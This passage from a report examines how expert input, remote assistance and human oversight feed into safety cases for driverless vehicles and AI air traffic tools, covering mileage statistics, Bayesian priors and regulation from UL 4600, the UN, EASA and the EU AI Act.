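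Working conditions also vary. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes 12-hour shifts for the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. No federal standard governs shift lengths or breaks. Waymo judges its agents on speed and accuracy, and Motional also measures the time taken to resolve a request. Staff need to be reasonably quick, but a company that rewards speed should check that it is not encouraging hasty answers about school buses.

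All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Markey's office argues that the refusal hides how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because its cars resolve most of them without an answer. It also says that competitors could learn from the figure.

Waymo's other figures do limit how much help its agents can give on each ride. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time, 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride even if they are never idle. They therefore cannot be driving the cars or watching them continuously. But the average does not show whether cars need help mostly with dirty seats or with school buses, so a count of requests by type, with the error rate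 for each, would be more useful than the total.

Markey's office is particularly concerned about signal delay and foreign staff. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. When an agent takes several seconds to read and answer a question, an extra tenth of a second matters little. The concern about foreign staff and their licences is more reasonable, since about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and rules about school buses differ between countries. Waymo trains these agents in the road rules where its cars operate and gives the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so moving all the work to the United States would not have prevented that error.

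### Advice for air traffic managers

The United States has started to use AI for air traffic advice on a longer timescale. In September 2026, the FAA introduced a tool called Strategic Management of Airspace Routing Trajectories (SMART). It covers the three main airports around Washington, and the FAA plans a wider rollout (Zawodny, 2026, *Feds to debut AI air traffic tool at BWI, DC airports before nationwide rollout*).

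SMART combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and weather disruption (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). The FAA says it predicts traffic flows and identifies "potential conflicts before they occur" (quoted in Graham, 2026, *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*). Traffic managers, unlike tactical controllers, regulate the overall flow of flights, for example by holding aircraft on the ground when a storm is approaching. Going by these descriptions, SMART gives managers forecasts to act on and does not instruct pilots, so people still make the decisions.

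Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, reports that many experts were sceptical about how the FAA was introducing the tool. Rose (2026), in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, discusses the tool in the context of growing public anxiety about AI and includes an explanation of how it works from the chief executive of its maker, Air Space Intelligence. Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, had also expressed doubts, but Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that a conversation with the head of the FAA eased some of them.

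Traffic managers have an advantage over safety drivers and remote agents because a congestion forecast usually leaves them time to consult colleagues and check the weather independently. But they can come to rely too much on the tool. If SMART fails to predict a build-up of traffic, a manager who has stopped looking for one may notice it late, just as the students overlooked what their instruments showed. A tool that serves many airports could also give every manager the same wrong forecast, so consulting a colleague might not reveal the error.

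The FAA could test for this on some days by having managers write down their own forecasts before they see SMART's, then comparing both with what happened. The comparison would show whether managers still catch the tool's mistakes, and making their own forecasts would keep them in practice for when it fails.

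## Using expert input as evidence that a system is safe

By the time a system is in service, its developer has gathered many kinds of expert input, including written rules, exam reports, reviewed takeovers and logs of remote answers. Somebody outside the development team then has to judge how far this input shows that the system is safe. A safety case lets them check the reasoning by setting out a claim about the system, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

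The American standard UL 4600 takes this approach to driverless vehicles. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, ties each safety case to a particular application in a specified environment. This restriction matters because a case built on dry roads in Phoenix does not cover snow in Boston.

### A small case for school buses

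Suppose a developer claims that, in one city, its vehicle stops for every school bus with flashing red lights and waits until the lights go off. The developer could argue for this from four narrower claims:

1. The vehicle's written rule matches the law, including on roads with a central barrier.
2. The vehicle recognises school buses and their signals early enough to stop.
3. Once it has recognised them, it stops and waits.
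4. No remote answer makes it leave early.

The main claim follows if all four are true, so the developer needs evidence for each. A good case also lists what would show that this evidence does not support the claim.

| Expert input | What it can support | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The developers intended the right behaviour (claim 1) | Another rule outranks this one, or the law differs on some roads |
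| Demonstrations | Training included careful drivers waiting for buses (claim 3) | Some of the recorded drivers passed the bus, or the policy behaves differently in closed loop |
| Corrections | The developers found and repaired known failures (claims 2 and 3) | The repair works only in the recorded scenes, or safety drivers braked too early for other faults to appear |
| Explanations | The vehicle stops because of the bus's signals (claim 2) | It still stops when someone edits the signals out of the images, so it may be copying the car ahead |
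| Examination | The finished vehicle stops in scenes its developers had not seen (claims 2 and 3) | The developers knew the scenes, or have changed the software since |
| Remote help | People resolve cases in which the vehicle is unsure (claim 4) | An agent wrongly reports that the signals are off, as happened in Austin |

Demonstrations are the weakest evidence, because they show only what the developer used for training. An examination is much better evidence, because it tests the finished vehicle. A software update could make any of the four claims false, so the developer should add a fifth claim, backed by records, that it repeats the tests after every release.

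The main claim is too strong because no finite test can show that a vehicle stops for every bus. The developer could instead claim that the vehicle fails to stop for fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses. If the test encounters are independent and typical of the city, 2,995 encounters in a row without a failure would support this claim at 95% confidence. A fleet can collect that many, whereas claims about deaths are much harder to test, so developers have good reason to write narrow claims.

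### How far mileage can go

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate a low death rate. If *R* is the probability of completing a mile without a death, the confidence *C* after *n* such miles is

*C* = 1 − *Rⁿ*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes *R*, the probability of driving a mile without a death, 0.9999999891. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below this benchmark, a fleet would have to drive *n* = about 275 million miles without a death. Here, 95% confidence means that a fleet with a rate worse than the benchmark would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

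A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. This is a minimum, since it assumes nobody dies. To estimate a fatality rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Measuring injuries is more practical because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million injury-free miles.

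Fleets have grown a great deal since then, so the distance no longer looks impossible. A fleet that drove 200 million miles without a death would support the claim at 89% confidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, Koopman called the RAND paper dated and noted that there had since been much work on the limits of such calculations.

One limitation of the formula is that it treats every mile as equally risky and independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that several failures in a row require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

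The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A company that updates its software every few weeks may never drive 275 million miles with one version. If it adds up the miles from dozens of versions in several cities, the total does not describe any single system. To count the old miles towards the new version, someone has to judge that the new version is no less safe, so the safety case depends partly on expert judgement even when the company means to rely on mileage alone.

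### What an expert's opinion is worth in miles

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to include expert judgement explicitly. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what experts believe about the death rate *λ* before the test, and updates it as the test miles accumulate.

A convenient choice is a Gamma distribution with shape 1, whose density is *b* exp(−*bλ*). Here *b* acts like a number of miles that the fleet has already driven without a fatal crash. After *n* more such miles, the probability that the death rate is below the human rate *λ*₀ is

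1 − exp(−(*b* + *n*)*λ*₀)

For 95%, *b* + *n* must be about 275 million miles. If the experts' opinion counts as 100 million miles, the fleet has to drive only 175 million. This reduction comes entirely from the prior, so the developer has to justify the prior as carefully as 100 million miles of test records.

The 100 million miles correspond to a 66% belief, before any driving, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Other levels of belief convert to miles in the same way.

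| Experts' confidence before the test | Worth in miles | Miles still to drive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 million | 211 million |
| 66% | 100 million | 175 million |
| 80% | 148 million | 127 million |
| 90% | 211 million | 64 million |
| 95% | 275 million | None |

The danger, shown in the last row, is that experts who are 95% sure at the start make the road test unnecessary, even if their confidence rests only on a good impression of the engineers.

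A second, less obvious problem is that an expert who says "I'm 66% sure" has stated only one probability, but the Gamma distribution also sets all the others. For example, it gives only a 3.8% chance that the car is more than three times as deadly as human drivers. The expert may never have considered that possibility, and might find 3.8% far too low.

### A more cautious calculation

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this by asking experts for only two judgements. The experts give their confidence *θ* that the car's death rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal *ε*, and the lowest rate that any car could achieve, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these judgements, so the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the one that leads to the lowest final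 confidence, and uses that result.

If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior puts a probability of *θ* exactly on the goal and the rest just above *p*, the rate that the developer wants to rule out. A car that is barely unacceptable is the hardest kind of bad car to expose by driving. After *n* miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is

*c* = *θ*(1 − *ε*)*ⁿ* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)*ⁿ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*]

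Zhao and colleagues set the goal as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. If the experts are 90% confident that the car meets this goal, it must drive 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. If they are 10% confident, it must drive 476 million. Their method requires fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's formula only when the experts' confidence is above about 50%.

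The safety goal matters as much as the experts' confidence that the car meets it. If they were 90% sure only that the car was twice as safe as human drivers, the required mileage would double to about 137 million miles. If they were 66% sure that it was merely as safe, no feasible mileage would help, because the worst prior would put the other 34% on a rate very slightly above the human one, too close to distinguish by driving. Under the Gamma distribution, the same 66% counted for 100 million miles, so that benefit came from the shape of the distribution rather than from the experts' judgement.

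A single death also greatly increases the mileage the method requires. At the same 90% confidence, the worst-case formula then requires about 1.56 billion miles to support the human-level claim, compared with 69 million for a record with no deaths. Under the worst-case prior, which is now different, a car that met the goal would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal. Zhao and colleagues consider this caution to be in the interest of public safety. A company might reasonably object that a random collision caused by another driver should not add 1.5 billion miles to the requirement, but to make that argument it would have to give the assessor further evidence about the lowest plausible fatality rate.

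A prior that is cautious for one purpose may be optimistic for another. For example, the worst-case prior for confidence in a limit is not the worst-case prior for the expected number of deaths. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses the first prior to calculate expected deaths will get a result that is too optimistic.

### Where 90% confidence could come from

Conservative inference keeps an assessor from relying on assumptions that the experts did not make, but its result can still be wrong if the experts are wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could reduce testing to a feasible level if there is already relatively high confidence in the vehicle, which the developer still has to justify.

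Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the proportion of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. This standard is hard to meet. If a panel had approved ten systems and all ten had proved safe, the kind of calculation Kalra and Paddock used for miles would support only the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the panel is right at least 74% of the time. Supporting a figure of 90% would take 29 correct approvals in a row, and there have not been 29 comparable robotaxi systems.

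An expert's 90% confidence is easier to justify for the simpler parts of a vehicle than for a learned planner with millions of parameters. Many driverless cars, for example, have a separate safety system that can stop them, and engineers can often build it without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods. The backup that stopped Motional's test car for a cyclist was of this kind.

Expert examinations could also help show that a system is safe if assessors compared exam results with what happened later. The instructors who graded Project Bluebird's agents broadly agreed with each other, which shows that they applied a shared standard. Their agreement doesn't show how much less often an agent with a good grade would lose separation in real traffic. NATS could learn something about this by checking whether its human trainees' exam grades predict their later safety records.

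The developer must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If experts became 90% confident after watching the car complete 50 million safe miles, those miles are already part of the prior. The assessor should either ask what the experts believed beforehand or leave those miles out of the test.

### New cities and new software

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a car that moves to a new city or receives new software. The experts also state their confidence *φ* that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in the old situation without a death, which is enough to support the human-level claim there.

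| Confidence that the change makes the car no less safe | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the experts are 99% rather than 100% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, the car needs another 19 million miles of driving. If they are 80% sure, it needs more miles than if the assessor had ignored its history and started again with a 90% belief that it met the goal. This is possible because the two calculations start from different beliefs. When the assessor starts again, the experts vouch directly for the new version, whereas the calculation that uses the car's history relies on their saying only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

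Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use expert judgement to give old evidence partial weight in a new context. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can stand in for about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less.

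The drop from 14% to 9% is a sensible reason to expect fewer failures, but it does not determine the 90% confidence that the example assumes, which someone still has to choose. The example also assumes that the software stays the same. An update makes the comparison harder, because the new version may drive better in general but worse around school buses.

### What standards and regulators ask for

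Most current guidance calls for a reasoned safety case and leaves the numbers to the developer. UL 4600, whose third edition, UL (2023), was still current in June 2026, requires an independent assessment of the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, and says design teams should add to its lists of topics. People who know the roads and the vehicle should choose these additions.

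*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that developers need such standards because the older ones, which deal with electronic failures and with functions that fall short of their purpose, are not enough for driving systems at Levels 3 to 5.

Two other documents, neither of them a law, focus on the learned parts. Researchers at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) in 2021. It takes developers through six stages, from defining what the learned component must do for safety to putting it into service, and offers a pattern of argument for each. Domain experts can review the safety requirements. Developers must not tune the model on the data that others will use to verify it. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, also calls for an assurance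 argument with evidence from the whole life of the system.

In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving that require audited safety management and driving at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions, for two groups of countries. UN News expected them to enter into force within about a month. However, the United Nations (2026) sent the formal notice for one version, the draft UN Regulation No. 185, to member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object, so that version is not yet in force in December 2026.

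The other version is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country decides how to adopt. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, explains that the regulation does not change American law by itself. The draft centres on a safety case, requires periodic internal and external audits, and sets no numerical limit on crashes. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or more tests if the evidence does not convince them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) adds that the draft covers the safety of interactions between the user and the driving system.

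Much therefore depends on what a competent driver would do. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they chose their reference driver. They could use data on real drivers, a description of good behaviour or both, and no approach would be presumed better. This would allow manufacturers to use expert judgement, but also to pick the comparison that suits them.

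Remote help is a more obvious gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a proposal to amend the draft UN Regulation, which mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The proposal would add separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Without them, a manufacturer might give little attention to the kind of wrong answer an agent gave in Austin.

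In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, how the system handles explanations and overrides, and which evidence may need independent assessment. The level of explanation should suit the safety risk and the situation.

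None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules. According to EASA, a June 2026 draft of its wider guidance adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, with comments due by 12 August.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal duty on human oversight, requires developers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes each change the amendment made.

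The new date depends on the type of system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management. For AI in regulated products, the law firm Cobalt gives 2 August 2028 and includes vehicles among the examples. But the Act largely leaves approved cars and aircraft to their own sectors' laws, whose drafters must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA's proposed specifications are a response to this. A robotaxi company should therefore look mainly to vehicle approval law for its duties, and not expect Article 14 to apply directly in 2028.

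A company could satisfy much of this guidance with a clear screen, a stop button and a training course. EASA's question about realistic roles comes closest to requiring proof that people catch mistakes. The guidance would be stronger if it required a measured result, such as the share of planted faults that remote agents or controllers notice during a normal shift.

### Evidence that expert input makes a difference

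There is little direct evidence that expert input or explanations make vehicles or air traffic safer in service. The best evidence comes from a few cases and concerns verdicts and individual faults.

Machine Basic Training provides the clearest example of experts changing a verdict. Instructors failed Hawk and Falcon on safety, although the automatic count of losses of separation gave no reason to fail them. This is close to comparing the same exam with and without expert judgement, but it covers only two agents, and nobody knows how often the faults the instructors found would have led to a loss of separation in real traffic.

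The nearest equivalent for explanations is the test in which CW-Net's display drew attention to a planner that could not handle cyclists, although the car had always stopped for them. The test had one car and no control group, so it cannot show how many faults a team would have found in the same hours of ordinary testing. Explanations can also do harm. In the apartment-price experiment, people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

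Aviation has detailed guidance on human involvement but few measured results. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) presents 165 requirements and describes their use on three prototypes, two for the cockpit and one for a control tower. The evaluation looked at whether design teams found the requirements acceptable and gained useful ideas from them. This is a reasonable first step, but it does not show that the requirements make a system safer.

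An aircraft's safety assessment includes assumptions about how the crew will respond to a failure. In the NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out that the industry has no well-established document on how to validate these assumptions or what justification to require. Manufacturers test them in their own ways, sometimes with pilots in simulators. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two standards committees to work on the problem.

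Neogi and colleagues also cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. This is good evidence that skilled people can deal with problems that designers did not foresee. But a study of successful rescues leaves out the occasions when pilots made things worse, so it can't measure pilots' net effect on safety.

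Simulation allows much cleaner comparisons. Ren and colleagues tested a planner before and after it learned from takeovers, and the ACAS X team tested its system as experts adjusted the penalties. Both sets of results depend on the simulated traffic or pilots behaving like real ones. A safety case can use such results to support a claim about a specific improvement, but it needs separate evidence that the improvement carries over to operation.

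Crash statistics come from real roads, but they measure the whole system at once. For example, figures on Waymo's website in March 2026 compare its cars with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 92% | 35 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 83% | 230 |
| Any injury | 82% | 544 |
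| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% | 62 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 85% | 39 |

The first row implies about three serious crashes, compared with 38 expected from the human benchmark. Even with some error in the benchmark, a difference this large is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than people do in those conditions. Deaths are too rare to establish whether the cars also have a lower death rate. Despite having fewer serious crashes, the cars failed repeatedly around school buses and construction zones.

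These figures also can't show how much the experts contributed. Every Waymo car combines written rules, recorded driving, human review, expensive sensors and remote assistance, and there is no similar fleet without the expert input to compare it with. The statistics would look the same if most of the safety record were due to laser sensors, which work in the dark.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment on assessors, which would put nobody at risk. They could give 60 safety assessors the same test results from a system with known faults, and add experts' findings for a random half. They could compare how often each group approved the system and how many faults it named. Some of the added findings should be wrong, because an assessor who accepts whatever an expert writes will approve an unsafe system whenever the expert misses the fault.
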